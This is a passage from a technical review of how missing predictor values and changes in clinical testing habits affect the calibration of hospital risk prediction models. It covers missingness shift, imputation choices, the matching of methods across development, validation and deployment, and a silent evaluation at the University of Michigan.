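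Delord (2026), in *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability*, measured how much the decision to order a lactate test adds to what the rest of the record shows about a patient's risk of death. Doctors measured lactate in the first 24 hours of 50.6% of 11,362 intensive care stays. Of the tested patients, 18.4% died in hospital, compared with 10.3% of the untested patients. Part of this gap reflects differences already in the record, such as the patient's level of consciousness. To allow for them, Delord fitted a model to the tested patients using only inputs that nearly every record had, including age, heart rate and creatinine, and applied it to the untested patients. It predicted a death rate of 12.3%, against the 10.3% observed, an overestimate of 1.95 percentage points (95% interval 0.75 to 3.17).

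The routine inputs thus explained about three quarters of the difference in mortality between tested and untested patients. The unexplained quarter is much smaller than the effect in the invented example, where the record contained nothing else about severity, but it still led the model to predict about a fifth too many deaths among untested patients.

Delord also explains why selective testing is sometimes harmless. If doctors decide whom to test using only the model's inputs, tested and untested patients with the same inputs have the same risk, however strongly those inputs influence the decision. Calibration suffers when doctors also respond to signs of illness that the model doesn't include. In the intensive care data, 78.1% of tested patients were on a ventilator, compared with 44.1% of untested ones, and the model did not include ventilation. In Delord's simulations with a yes-or-no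 outcome, testing based on the model's inputs produced practically no error, while testing based on a sign outside the model led to an overestimate of about five percentage points among untested patients. Supplying the true value of the missing test removed only about half of that overestimate, because a single test measures the underlying illness imperfectly. In the intensive care data, filling in missing lactate values from those of similar tested patients did not help, leaving an overestimate of 2.00 points.

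These comparisons are between patients in one dataset, so they show that the decision to test carries extra information but not how much that information varies between hospitals. A hospital with outcome data can run the same check on its own patients.

### When missingness shift is only covariate shift

*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) formally defines the problem. Missingness shift occurs when the source and deployment populations have the same joint distribution P(X, Y), where X includes unmeasured values, but different processes determine which values go missing. Hospitals A and B fit this definition exactly if X includes severity.

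The paper's main positive result is that missingness shift can reduce to covariate shift, which leaves a correct model correct. The result needs these assumptions:

- The model receives the mask along with the recorded values, so that it can tell a missing value from a real zero.
- In both populations, each value goes missing either with a constant probability, independent of everything else, or with a probability that depends only on covariates that are never missing.

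Under these assumptions, P(Y | recorded values, mask) is the same in the source and in deployment. To see why, write x_c for the covariates that are always present and x_m for the others. The probability of seeing a particular outcome, record and mask together is a sum over all the values of x_m that are compatible with the record:

Σ P(M = m | x_c) × P(Y, x_m, x_c) = P(M = m | x_c) × Σ P(Y, x_m, x_c).

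The testing policy appears only in P(M = m | x_c). That factor does not depend on x_m, so it moves outside the sum. It also does not depend on Y, so dividing by the total over both outcomes cancels it. The result depends only on the patients and equals P(Y | recorded values), so under these assumptions the two risks from the start of the section are equal.

Hospital A breaks the second assumption because its doctors test according to severity, which is never in the record. The probability that a patient there both has the test and dies is

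0.9 × 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.076.

The testing rates, 0.9 and 0.1, differ between the two terms, so they cannot be factored out of the sum. At Hospital B the corresponding sum is 0.26 × (0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.05), and the 0.26 cancels, but the condition must hold at both hospitals. If both recorded severity for every patient, for instance as a triage category, the reduction would hold. A model given that category would predict 40% or 5% whether or not the patient had the test, and would be right at both hospitals.

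Reducing the problem to covariate shift does not guarantee good predictions. Suppose nurses at the source hospital test lactate in everyone whose systolic pressure is below 100, while nurses at the new hospital use a cutoff of 90. Pressure is always in the record, so both rules satisfy the second assumption. But the training data include no patients with a pressure of 95 and no lactate result, and the new hospital has many of them, so the model's predictions for them are extrapolations. Zhou and colleagues also note that a model may need to be more complex when the mask is an input, since the right use of each value can depend on which others are present.

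### Missing values recorded as zero

Many records have no mask to show which values are missing. A database may store "no vaccination on file" in the same way as "not vaccinated". Zhou and colleagues found this problem at a regional healthcare provider, whose records listed 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. Public health data put the true share of vaccinated adults in the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had presumably been vaccinated at pharmacies or stadiums that did not inform the provider. If the provider added a vaccination question to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise sharply even with the same patients.

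A hypothetical example shows how such a jump affects calibration. Suppose 80% of patients are vaccinated and have a 2% risk of a severe infection, while the other 20% have a 10% risk. The hospital's records miss half of the vaccinations, at random. Two-thirds of the patients marked "no" are then vaccinated, so the group's risk is 4.7%, and a model trained on these records predicts that risk for them. Once the form captures every vaccination, "no" means unvaccinated and the true risk is 10%, so the model underestimates it by more than half. A separate "unknown" category would have avoided this, because patients marked "no" would have had a 10% risk both before and after the change.

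Zhou and colleagues studied what they call underreporting completely at random. Each covariate is replaced by zero with its own constant probability, independently of everything else, and neither the probabilities nor which values were replaced is known. Their theorems concern squared error rather than calibration. They prove that the covariate shift assumption fails in this setting, so the model has to change. Without adaptation, a linear model can do badly if two inputs carry the same information, but the source hospital nearly always loses one and the deployment hospital nearly always loses the other. The model learns to rely on the input that is usually available at the source hospital, and in deployment it does no better than predicting the average outcome for everyone.

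The source model can do far worse than predicting the average when measurements are missing. Suppose Y = 3X₁ + X₂ plus noise and X₂ = −3X₁ plus noise, where X₁ and all the noise terms have variance 1. If X₁ is missing from every deployment record, the source model still gives X₂ a coefficient of 1. The right coefficient is then 0.1, because a high X₂ suggests a low X₁. The source model's squared error is five times that of predicting the average, and larger coefficients on X₁ in both equations increase this ratio without limit.

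Under these assumptions, developers can repair the model even though they cannot tell from the data how many values are missing. A recorded vaccination rate of 25% could mean that 25% of patients are vaccinated, or that 50% are and half of the vaccinations go unrecorded. But the true rate is the same in both populations, so developers can use the ratio of the recorded rates to calculate how much more one hospital loses than the other. If 80% of source records and 40% of deployment records show a vaccination, deployment loses half of the vaccinations that the source would have recorded. Developers can delete half of the positive entries from the source data at random and retrain the model on the result. Zhou and colleagues prove that this reproduces the deployment distribution, provided that no source covariate is always missing and that deployment loses at least as many values of every covariate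 as the source does. For linear models, they derive a formula that also works when deployment loses fewer values.

The correction worked well on simulated data but made predictions worse on real patients. In the simulated example with two redundant inputs, it reduced the linear model's average squared error from 1.26 times the variance of the outcome to 0.19 times, compared with 0.18 for a model trained on labeled deployment data. The team then predicted death within 48 hours at two hospitals in eICU, a database of intensive care records from across the United States. When they moved the model from the second hospital to the first, the correction raised its squared error from 0.143 to 0.439. In the other direction, the error rose from 0.122 to 0.373. A model that gave every patient the average risk had an error of about 0.09 at both hospitals. Zhou and colleagues point out that the hospitals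 probably differed in their patients as well as their records, and that doctors do not skip tests at random. The method is therefore best suited to a sudden clerical change within one hospital, such as a new intake form.

### Extending the theory to tests ordered for unrecorded reasons

Stokes, Do and colleagues (2025) study MNAR data, the case Hospital A represents, in *Domain Adaptation under MNAR Missingness*. They assume that the source and deployment populations have the same distribution of complete covariates and the same outcome risk given the complete covariates and the mask. Even so, the risk given the recorded values and the mask generally differs between the populations, because the testing policy no longer cancels out of the calculation. The standard remedy for covariate shift, giving more weight to source patients who resemble deployment patients, is then not enough, because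 patients with identical records have different risks in the two places.

Their solution is to fill in the missing values separately in each population and then apply the usual methods to the completed data. The main theorem applies when developers with enough patients can estimate the risk given complete data as accurately as they like. The error that remains in deployment is the probability that a value is missing multiplied by an average squared error among patients who lack it. This error approaches zero as missing values become rare or as the imputed values converge to the true ones. If risk also varies smoothly with the missing covariate, smaller imputation errors lead to smaller prediction errors.

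Convergence to the true values is hard to achieve, because no amount of data lets a hospital work out a patient's unmeasured lactate exactly from age and heart rate. Stokes and colleagues also note that when a value is missing because of what it would have been, the full distribution cannot be recovered from the data without assumptions about its mathematical form. The theorem does not help with Hospital A unless someone records severity for at least some patients. If the covariates leave out severity, the shared-risk assumption fails, because a patient with a high lactate result has a 36.5% risk at A and a 22.5% risk at B.

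The team compared 18 imputation methods in about 120,000 simulations. Prediction error rose with imputation error, as the theorem implies, and errors in the source data mattered at least as much as errors in the deployment data. The most accurate methods used the outcomes of deployment patients, which developers in this situation would not have, and were among the worst without them.

They then transferred a model of death in intensive care between eICU hospitals in the South (39,433 patients) and the Northeast (8,158 patients). On average, 17.9% of values were missing in the South and 13.4% in the Northeast. Neural-network imputation generally gave the best results, but no method was much better than filling in the average. A classifier could usually identify a patient's region from their record, which leaves few comparable patients for reweighting. Models trained on the deployment region's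 own outcomes did much better, so the relationship between the covariates and death probably differed between regions too. The study reports AUROC and mean squared error. Because mean squared error combines calibration with discrimination, the results do not show how much any method would improve calibration.

### Changes in when doctors test

Hospitals differ in whether they order a test and how often they repeat it. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* uses the term "clinical presence" for the whole pattern of contact between a patient and the health system, and describes it by which measurements exist at each encounter and how much time has passed since the last one. In a clinical presence shift, this pattern changes, but the distribution of the underlying covariates stays the same, and so does the outcome risk given those covariates and the pattern.

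Developers often discard information about the pattern of missing measurements in the hope that the model will transfer better. The paper tests this on 31,692 patients from the MIMIC-III database, all from one Boston hospital, using 21 laboratory tests from their first 24 hours in intensive care. It uses the C-index, an extension of the AUROC to survival times, which is the chance that the model gives the higher risk to whichever of two patients dies sooner. When the researchers split patients at random, a model that saw only the latest results had a C-index of 0.739 for deaths within seven days. Adding the number of times doctors had ordered each test raised it to 0.768.

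To create a shift, the researchers trained models on patients admitted on weekdays and tested them on patients admitted at weekends. In the first day, doctors measured glucose an average of 3.3 times for weekday patients and 2.5 times for weekend patients, though they ordered some other tests more often at weekends. For each method, the "transfer loss" is the difference in C-index between the model trained on weekday patients and one trained on the same number of weekend patients.

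| Method | What it uses | Transfer loss, 7 days (SD) | Transfer loss, 30 days (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Results in order, without timing or mask | 0.032 (0.017) | 0.020 (0.014) |
| Count | Latest results and number of tests | 0.020 (0.013) | 0.022 (0.012) |
| Feature | Results in order, timing and mask | 0.015 (0.011) | 0.021 (0.012) |
| DeepJoint | As Feature, and also predicts the next tests | 0.014 (0.012) | 0.013 (0.010) |

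DeepJoint, the paper's own neural network, learns to predict survival, when the patient will next be tested, and which tests will be done. Training on several related tasks is meant to make the network less sensitive to small changes in its inputs. The supporting theorem applies only to infinitesimally small changes, and the paper acknowledges that differences between medical settings are unlikely to be that small.

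The paper concludes that ignoring clinical presence makes models transfer worse, but the evidence is weak. The differences between methods are about as large as their standard deviations, and at 30 days the model that ignored clinical presence lost no more performance than the one that used it as an input. A more cautious reading is that ignoring clinical presence did not improve transfer. Weekend patients were also sicker, with a death rate of 15.2% compared with 12.7%, so testing was not the only thing that changed. The transfer experiment also did not measure calibration.

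### When clinicians know which inputs matter

Introducing a prediction model can change what clinicians record. Groenwold calls this "the curse of knowing" and illustrates it with cholesterol. General practitioners tend not to measure cholesterol in patients they consider healthy, so a missing value is a good sign, possibly a better one than a low result. A cardiovascular model can use missing values to help predict risk. But once doctors learn that the model uses cholesterol, they may begin to measure it in healthy patients too. A measurement then no longer implies that a doctor was worried, so the model will overestimate those patients' risk.

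Groenwold modeled the consequences with 20,000 simulated patients, about 34% of whom had the outcome. Risk depended on two predictors, only one of which could be measured. Doctors measured it in about half of the patients, mostly those with a high value of either predictor. One model replaced missing values with zero and included an indicator for missingness. Another used multiple imputation, which fills gaps with random draws from a statistical model. Groenwold then applied both models to 20,000 new patients under several testing policies. In the table, the error is the average predicted risk minus the true risk, in percentage points. The intercept is the calibration intercept, which is positive when a model underestimates risk.

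| Whom doctors test in deployment | Indicator: error | Indicator: intercept | Indicator: AUROC | Imputation: error | Imputation: intercept | Imputation: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same patients as before | −0.4 | 0.02 | 0.70 | −0.5 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Everyone | +10.4 | −0.47 | 0.66 | −4.2 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| A random half | −2.4 | 0.12 | 0.54 | −4.3 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| No one | −15.1 | 0.78 | 0.50 | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable |

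While testing habits stayed the same, the indicator model was well calibrated and had a higher AUROC than a model built and tested on complete data (0.66), because the mask carried information about the unobservable predictor. When doctors tested everyone, the indicator model overestimated risk by about 10 points. Under random testing, which resembles Hospital B, its average error of −2.4 points combined an overestimate of about 10 points for tested patients with an underestimate of about 15 for untested ones.

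Multiple imputation was less affected when testing changed, but the comparison probably overstates its performance. Its AUROC was as high with a random half of the values missing as with none missing. This suggests that the imputation used the patients' outcomes, which a hospital does not know when it makes a prediction. Groenwold presents the simulation as an illustration based on a single set of artificial data and does not recommend either method. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) compares combinations of methods more systematically and allows the reason for missingness to change between development, validation and deployment.

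Groenwold expects the way a hospital presents a model to affect how much testing changes. A score chart lists its inputs, so doctors who use one know which measurements count. Doctors may be unaware of the inputs to software that runs in the background and flags high-risk patients, and they may keep ordering tests as before. This prediction is plausible, but the simulation assumes the changes in testing and is not based on observations of real doctors. Hiding the inputs also would not prevent changes in testing that have other causes, such as a new laboratory contract or a revised guideline.

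## Testing a model with the missing-data method it will use on patients

A hospital that runs a risk model has to decide how to handle patients who are missing one of the inputs. The developers faced a similar decision when they fitted the model to incomplete records, as did the researchers who validated it (tested it on new patients). These groups often choose differently. *External validation of multivariable prediction models*, a 2014 review of 78 validation studies, found that 64% had dropped every patient with a missing value and that 54% did not mention missing data. If a hospital makes predictions for patients with missing values, it learns little from a calibration curve that excludes such patients.

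The hospital's choice is also narrower than the researchers'. Its software handles one patient at a time, and nobody knows that patient's outcome yet.

### How each method handles one new patient

For the 71-year-old with a heart rate of 118 and no lactate result, the simplest policy is to refuse a prediction until someone measures lactate. Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*, expect simple tools that clinicians fill in by hand to work this way, while software built into the record system is better placed to impute. But at Hospital A in the previous section, refusal would leave 740 of 1,000 patients without a prediction unless doctors ordered more tests.

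Mean imputation replaces a missing value with a stored average, or with the most common category for inputs such as sex. It ignores what the patient's age and heart rate suggest about a missing lactate value. It also gives the wrong risk, as does any method that fills in a single expected value. Suppose the patient's lactate is equally likely to be normal or high, and the model gives a 5% risk if it is normal and 50% if it is high. The patient's risk is the average, 27.5%. But a logistic model adds up log-odds, so a lactate value halfway between the two gives log-odds halfway between those of 5% and 50%, which is a risk of 19%.

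Muller, Scornet and Josse (2025), in *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works*, derive an approximate correction. Let L be the log-odds when the missing inputs take their expected values, and let v be the variance that those inputs contribute to the log-odds among patients with the same recorded values. If the inputs are normally distributed within each mask group, the correct log-odds are about

L / √(1 + 0.39v),

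and the resulting risk is within 3.6 percentage points of the true one. With v = 1 the divisor is 1.18, and with v = 4 it is 1.60. A model with perfect coefficients therefore makes predictions that are too extreme for patients who lack important measurements. Its calibration slope among them would be roughly 0.85 in the first case and 0.62 in the second.

Regression imputation predicts the missing lactate from the rest of the record, using an equation that the developers fitted to patients who had the test. The hospital needs to store only that equation. An equation that uses heart rate fails if heart rate is missing too, so some developers use only inputs that every record contains. The method still fills in a single expected value, but v is smaller than under mean imputation if the recorded values help predict lactate.

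Multiple imputation draws several plausible lactate values at random from a distribution that depends on the rest of the record. The software computes a risk for each draw and can average them. With many draws, the average approaches the correct 27.5% in the example above, because it averages risks instead of lactate values. This is hard to do in practice because standard software does not export the imputation model. The usual workaround is to add the new patient to the development data and rerun the whole imputation. Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, object that this is slow and requires the hospital to store the development patients' data securely.

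A missingness indicator is an extra input that equals 1 when lactate is missing. Developers combine it with one of the methods above. If they combine it with filling in a constant, the choice of constant doesn't matter, because the indicator's coefficient offsets any change in it. The indicator shifts the predicted risk of every patient missing lactate by the same amount on the log-odds scale, but it doesn't let the model give heart rate more weight when lactate is missing.

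Pattern sub-models can do that. The developers fit a separate model for each mask, using only patients with that mask and only the inputs they have, and the software picks the one that matches the new patient's mask. With P predictors there are 2^P masks, so two predictors need four models, one of which has no inputs and gives everyone the same risk, and 12 predictors need 4,096. But in 18 of 20 datasets that Muller and colleagues examined, the ten most common masks covered over 80% of records. One dataset, on soybeans, had 36 inputs and over 68 billion possible masks, but only nine occurred. Rarer masks are still a problem because they may have too few patients to fit a sub-model, and a mask that never occurred in development has no model.

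Mercaldo and Blume (2018), in *Missing data and prediction*, report that sub-models generally predicted better than mean imputation, multiple imputation and complete-case methods, and stayed accurate when values were not missing at random. That accuracy depends on testing habits staying the same, because a sub-model estimates the risk given both the recorded values and the mask, and this risk changed between Hospitals A and B.

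*Handling missing predictor values when validating and applying a prediction model* (Hoogland, van Barreveld and colleagues, 2020) used simulations and a Dutch cohort of patients with implanted defibrillators to compare methods that can run on a single new patient: sub-models, weighted averages over the possible missing values, and imputation. Imputation performed best overall, according to Statistics Views' *Layman's abstract for paper on handling missing predictor values*. But this ranking may not hold for calibration, because the simulations measured discrimination and squared prediction error.

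### Whether imputation should use the outcome

Statisticians usually advise developers to include the outcome when they fill in missing predictors with random draws. For example, patients who died probably had higher lactate, and the imputed values should reflect that. Mi and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that the imputation model must include the outcome when developers use random draws and must exclude it when they replace each missing value with a single expected value.

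An example with a continuous outcome shows why. Suppose Y = X + noise, where X has variance 1 and the noise has variance 3. Half of the X values are missing completely at random, and there are no other predictors. The developers fill in the gaps and regress Y on X. The correct coefficient is 1.

| What fills the gap | Outcome left out | Outcome used |
|---|---|---|
| A random draw | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| The expected value | 1.0 | 1.6 |

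Random draws that ignore the outcome Y are unrelated to it, so they halve the estimated relationship between X and Y, while draws that use Y restore it. Filling in the average without using Y reduces the covariance of X and Y and the variance of X by the same proportion, so their ratio, the coefficient, is unchanged. Filling in expected values that use Y is the worst choice. These values lie exactly on a line with Y, without the scatter of real values, so the relationship looks stronger than it is.

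A hospital that imputes with random draws can't use the outcome, which is unknown when the model makes its prediction. Suppose the developers used the outcome to impute X and obtained the correct coefficient of 1, but the hospital replaces each missing X with one random draw. For the half of its patients who are missing X, the model then applies a coefficient of 1 to noise. This makes the predictions too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.5. A coefficient of 0.5 would misstate how X relates to Y, but it would give the hospital a calibration slope of 1.

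Sisk and colleagues found this pattern in a much larger simulation. They ran 864 configurations 200 times each, generating 10,000 patients per run, half for development and half for validation. One of the two predictors was missing in 10% to 75% of patients. When the hospital would impute missing values, models were far better calibrated if developers had also left the outcome out of the imputation. Multiple imputation with the outcome worked best for models that would be used only on complete records. Models developed using regression imputation with the outcome were badly calibrated in every setting.

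Muller and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their simulations, multiple imputation approached the correct risks only if developers had used the outcome, even though it was hidden at prediction time. The two teams probably disagree because they treated the draws differently. Muller and colleagues averaged the predicted risks over many draws. Sisk and colleagues scored the predictions from each draw separately and then averaged the scores, although they concede that averaging the predictions may be closer to real use. In the example above, averaging the predictions cancels the noise. A patient with a missing X gets the average prediction, everyone else gets the prediction for their real X, and the coefficient of 1 is right for both. This explanation is supported by Muller and colleagues' finding that a version that used the outcome but took only a single draw recovered the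 correct coefficients and still predicted poorly.

"Multiple imputation without the outcome" can refer to at least two procedures that need different coefficients, so a hospital that uses multiple imputation has to specify how many draws the software takes and whether it averages them.

Sisk and colleagues also tested missingness indicators, which made little difference in most settings. The indicators helped when missingness depended on the outcome, provided the hospital would accept incomplete records. If the hospital required complete records, the same indicators made the model underestimate risk on average. Patients who had the outcome were more likely to lack the measurement, so the model had learned to associate complete records with lower risk, and it applied that association to every patient at the hospital. In a simulation of falls among older adults with repeated visits, *Imputation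 and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* found no overall benefit from indicators, though its imputation of yes-or-no variables was only slightly better than guessing.

### Six hundred scenarios and five ways to deploy

*Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, by Tsvetanova and colleagues, is the most systematic test of how the stages fit together. They simulated 100,000 patients for development and another 100,000 for validation, to limit sampling error. Two predictors determined each patient's risk of an outcome that 20% of patients had. The first predictor was missing for 10%, 20% or 50% of patients, and the second was always present. They varied the reason for missingness separately in the two datasets. They also varied the first predictor's type, its effect and its correlation with the second. This gave 600 scenarios, each repeated 100 times.

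The team considered five strategies for handling missing data in deployment: using complete records only, mean imputation, regression imputation, multiple imputation without the outcome, and pattern sub-models. For each strategy, they calculated model degradation and validation bias. Model degradation is the difference in performance between the developed model and the true model, the equation that generated the data, when both are used with the hospital's missing-data method. Validation bias is the difference between the developed model's performance with the hospital's method and its performance in a validation study that uses a different method. The team calculated both differences for the calibration intercept, the calibration slope, the AUROC and the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted risks.

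For a hospital that requires complete records, the right method depended on why values were missing. The table leaves out models both developed and validated on complete data, which caused no problem whatever the reason for the missing values.

| Missingness depends on | Development methods with little degradation | Validation methods without bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (MCAR) | Complete cases, multiple imputation with the outcome, sub-models | The same three |
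| The other predictor (MAR) | The same three | Multiple imputation with the outcome |
| The other predictor and the missing value itself (MNAR) | Complete cases, sub-models | None |
| The other predictor and the outcome | Multiple imputation with the outcome | Multiple imputation with the outcome |
| The other predictor, the missing value and the outcome | None | None |

The paper lists the third mechanism as MCAR, which must be a slip, because missingness there depends on the value that is missing. This row also shows that a method can be suitable for developing a model but not for validating it. Dropping incomplete patients from the development data gave a sound model, because among patients with the same two predictor values, those with and without gaps had the same risk. But dropping incomplete patients from the validation data gave a misleading estimate of performance, because the patients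 who remained were not typical of everyone.

The reason data were missing mattered much less under the strategies that allow gaps. For a hospital that fills gaps with averages, developing the model with any method other than mean imputation worsened calibration, and validating it with any other method gave biased results, whatever the reason for the gaps. The same was true for a hospital that uses multiple imputation without the outcome. For one that uses regression imputation, mismatched methods again did worse, although the error from multiple imputation with the outcome was often small. Sub-models must by definition be developed as sub-models, and only validation with those sub-models was unbiased.

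Bias in the validation results depended mainly on how the validation study handled missing data, and much less on how the developers had handled it. Tsvetanova and colleagues conclude that researchers testing an existing model should handle missing data the way the hospital plans to, even if the developers used a different method.

### Lung surgery patients and the QRISK mismatch

The team repeated the comparison on 6,600 patients who had part of a lung removed in Manchester or Liverpool between 2012 and 2018. Of these, 204 (3.1%) died within 90 days of surgery. Five of the model's 12 predictors had missing values. The lung diffusion test, which measures how well gas passes from the lungs into the blood, was missing for 1,208 patients, creatinine for 606, body mass index for 569, performance status for 103 and sex for six. The team drew 100 random samples with replacement, developed models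 on each and validated them on the original 6,600.

The choice of method mattered less here. Validation with regression imputation gave nearly the same results as with multiple imputation, so either could replace the other. Mean imputation, sub-models and dropping incomplete patients gave quite different results from those two. For a model developed with mean imputation and intended for a hospital that fills in missing values with averages, most validation methods came close, but dropping incomplete patients did not.

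These data were a mild test because the registry had removed every variable with more than 20% missing values before the team received the data, and the remaining gaps carried almost no information about death. Of patients without a diffusion test, 3.3% died, compared with 3.0% of those with one. A mismatch could do more harm in an emergency department, where doctors order tests for patients who worry them. With only 204 deaths, the data give a rough picture of calibration. The team also could not check the strategy of refusing incomplete records, because no complete version of the data existed.

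QRISK, the cardiovascular risk model used in British general practice, is a prominent example of a mismatch between development and use. According to Tsvetanova and colleagues, its developers used multiple imputation with the outcome, which suits complete records, but the deployed tool fills gaps with averages or the most common category so that general practitioners can use it without, for example, a cholesterol result. Ma, Altman and Collins, in *Assessing the impact of handling missing data when validating a prognostic model*, studied how missing data affect the validation of an earlier version, QRISK2, in a large British database. They removed between 5% and 75% of values and compared dropping incomplete patients with three kinds of multiple imputation. None of these four methods is the one the deployed tool uses to fill blank fields.

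Because of this mismatch, tests of this kind cannot show whether QRISK is well or badly calibrated for patients with gaps in their records. If doctors skip the test mostly in healthy patients, as in Groenwold's cholesterol example, filling the gaps with an average from measured patients would probably make the untested patients' predicted risks too high. Tsvetanova and colleagues suggest that a tool that accepts both complete and incomplete records ideally needs two models, each developed and validated for its own use, and note that developers rarely do this.

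Other teams have planned for the difference without testing it. In *Adaptation of Clinical Prediction Models for Application in Local Settings*, researchers in Utrecht used multiple imputation when validating models for surgical patients on 3,822 people, but designed separate imputation models for live use. By contrast, the *Protocol for development and validation of postpartum cardiovascular disease (CVD) risk prediction* chooses a method for each predictor based on what the team expects in use. A diagnosis not on file counts as absent. Blood tests that doctors order selectively get a missingness indicator, and predictors that should always be present in use get multiple imputation.

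### How far the matching rule holds

Part of the case for matching is true by definition. Tsvetanova and colleagues measured validation bias against performance under the hospital's own method, so, as they acknowledge, a validation study that uses the same method must have zero bias. The simulation adds evidence that mismatches distort the results under every mechanism, and that the distortion can be large enough to matter. The measure of model degradation has a different weakness. Its benchmark is the true model, whose coefficients are right for complete records but not necessarily the best for records with filled-in averages. A developed model can therefore differ from the benchmark because it is better calibrated.

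Mi and colleagues also compared ways of handling missing values in validation, but they judged each method by how closely it recovered the performance that the complete data would have shown. They tested the methods on simulated breast cancer patients after deleting some of the values. Regression imputation without the outcome came closer than dropping incomplete patients in every setting, even with only 5% of one variable missing. They also recommend resampling the patients first and imputing separately in each sample, because imputing first lets information from the development patients leak into the test. This advice is sound for estimating how the model performs on complete records. For a hospital that will predict from incomplete records, even a method that recovered complete-data performance perfectly would give too favorable an estimate.

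Matching also does not guarantee calibration within each mask group. Suppose two predictors have a correlation of 0.75 and each should have a coefficient of 0.5, but the first is missing completely at random for half of the patients. When the first is missing, the second should have a coefficient of 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.875, because it also partly predicts the missing value. A model developed with mean imputation has to use the same coefficient for the second predictor in both groups. For a continuous outcome, where the arithmetic is exact, that coefficient is 0.76, and the first predictor's is 0.30. In a matched validation, the calibration slope would be 1.00 overall, but 0.91 among patients with complete records and 1.15 among those with gaps. Regression imputation and sub-models would both be calibrated in each group in this example. Muller and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simulation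 where values were not missing at random. Mean imputation with indicators misclassified about 2 percentage points more patients than sub-models overall, but 5 points more in two of the mask groups.

Tsvetanova and colleagues also assumed in their simulation that the validation patients represent those the hospital will treat. If testing habits change after validation, the hospital can use the same method that researchers tested and still get miscalibrated predictions, as Hospital B did. Only one of the two predictors had missing values, so they could not test how regression imputation performs when it must predict one missing value from a record that lacks several others.

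*Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (Martin, Bladon and colleagues, 2026) advises against refitting the imputation equations on the validation data, because this gives biased estimates of how the model will perform. *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values in clinical practice* (Nijman, Hoogland and colleagues, 2021) recommends updating imputation models for each new setting. In that study, calibration deteriorated when the imputation model came from an outside cohort, but discrimination stayed about the same, so a hospital that checked only the AUROC would have missed the problem. A hospital can follow both recommendations by updating the equations on one group of patients, freezing them and testing the frozen version on another group. If the developers did not specify a missing-data method, Riley and colleagues suggest that a validation study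 try several plausible ones, though they call the subject unresolved.

Real development datasets are also far smaller than 100,000 patients. Martin and colleagues simulated models with gaps in all ten predictors. Under the standard formula, which assumes complete data, 897 patients were needed to keep the calibration slope at about 0.9. With complete data, 53% of models developed on that many patients had a slope between 0.9 and 1.1. When 40% to 60% of patients had at least one missing value, fewer than 40% of models did, and typical slopes were even lower if the patients in deployment also had gaps. Some scenarios needed twice as many patients to compensate. As a rough guide, the team suggests dividing the standard sample size by the share of patients with complete records, so 40% incomplete records would raise 897 to about 1,500. Some imputation methods need fewer patients than others,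 but Martin and colleagues warn against choosing one for that reason. If the method the hospital will use needs more data than the developers have, they should collect more or use fewer predictors.

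## Measuring calibration on records as they stood at the moment of prediction

A validation study can test a model on the wrong records even if it handles missing data exactly as the hospital will. Researchers usually take their data from an archive, where staff and software keep adding to records and correcting them for weeks. A live model receives each record earlier, when it has more gaps and mistakes. Measuring the live model's calibration therefore requires a copy of each record, including its mask, from the moment of prediction.

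### What changes after the prediction

Nurses may enter a noon blood pressure at the end of a shift and backdate it, so the archive shows a noon value that no software could have read at noon. Doctors cancel medication orders or change their dates. Coders add diagnoses after the patient has gone home. A model tested on the finished record may use a diagnosis that nobody had made yet, which makes it look better than it will be on the ward.

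Late results also change what a missing value means, which creates a missingness shift between the archived and live records of the same patients. Suppose doctors order lactate for 400 of 1,000 patients. Those 400 have a 20% risk of dying, and the other 600 have a 5% risk. In the archive every order has a result, so a model that uses only whether a result exists learns to predict 20% for patients with a result and 5% for those without, and it is perfectly calibrated there. When the model runs live, half of the 400 results are still pending. The 800 patients without a result now include 200 whose risk is 20%, so 8.75% of the 800 die, but the model predicts 5% for all of them. Across all 1,000 patients, it predicts 80 deaths and 110 occur.

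### A silent year at the University of Michigan

In a silent evaluation, a model scores real patients on live data, but nobody involved in their care sees the scores. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) used one to separate two reasons a model may do worse in use than in testing: changes in patients and clinical practice ("temporal shift") and differences in how software extracts and processes the data ("infrastructure shift").

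Their model estimates the risk that a hospital patient will test positive for *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that often spreads in hospitals. It is a logistic regression with 8,070 yes-or-no inputs, trained on 175,934 admissions from 2013 to 2017. The archive received data between a day and a week late, so the team built a second data feed with a delay of under eight hours, the length of a nursing shift. From July 10, 2020 to June 30, 2021, the model scored every eligible patient daily, covering 26,864 admissions, 188 of which (0.7%) led to an infection.

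After the year ended, the team extracted the same admissions again from the archive and ran the model on them. Comparing these archived records with the previous year's archive (25,341 admissions) isolates temporal shift, because both came through the same software. Comparing them with the live records isolates infrastructure shift, because the patients are the same.

| | AUROC | Brier score (lower is better) |
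|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, archived records | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, archived records | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live records | 0.767 | 0.189 |
| Loss from temporal shift | −0.005 | 0.023 |
| Loss from infrastructure shift | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| Total loss | 0.011 | 0.025 |

(The Brier losses do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The paper's abstract attributes the gap mainly to infrastructure shift. That is true of the AUROC. It was slightly higher in the second year's archive than in the first year's, so infrastructure shift accounts for more than the whole fall. But roughly nine-tenths of the loss in Brier score came from temporal shift, as the paper's results section notes. The fall in AUROC may also be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the gap (−0.033 to 0.056) includes zero.

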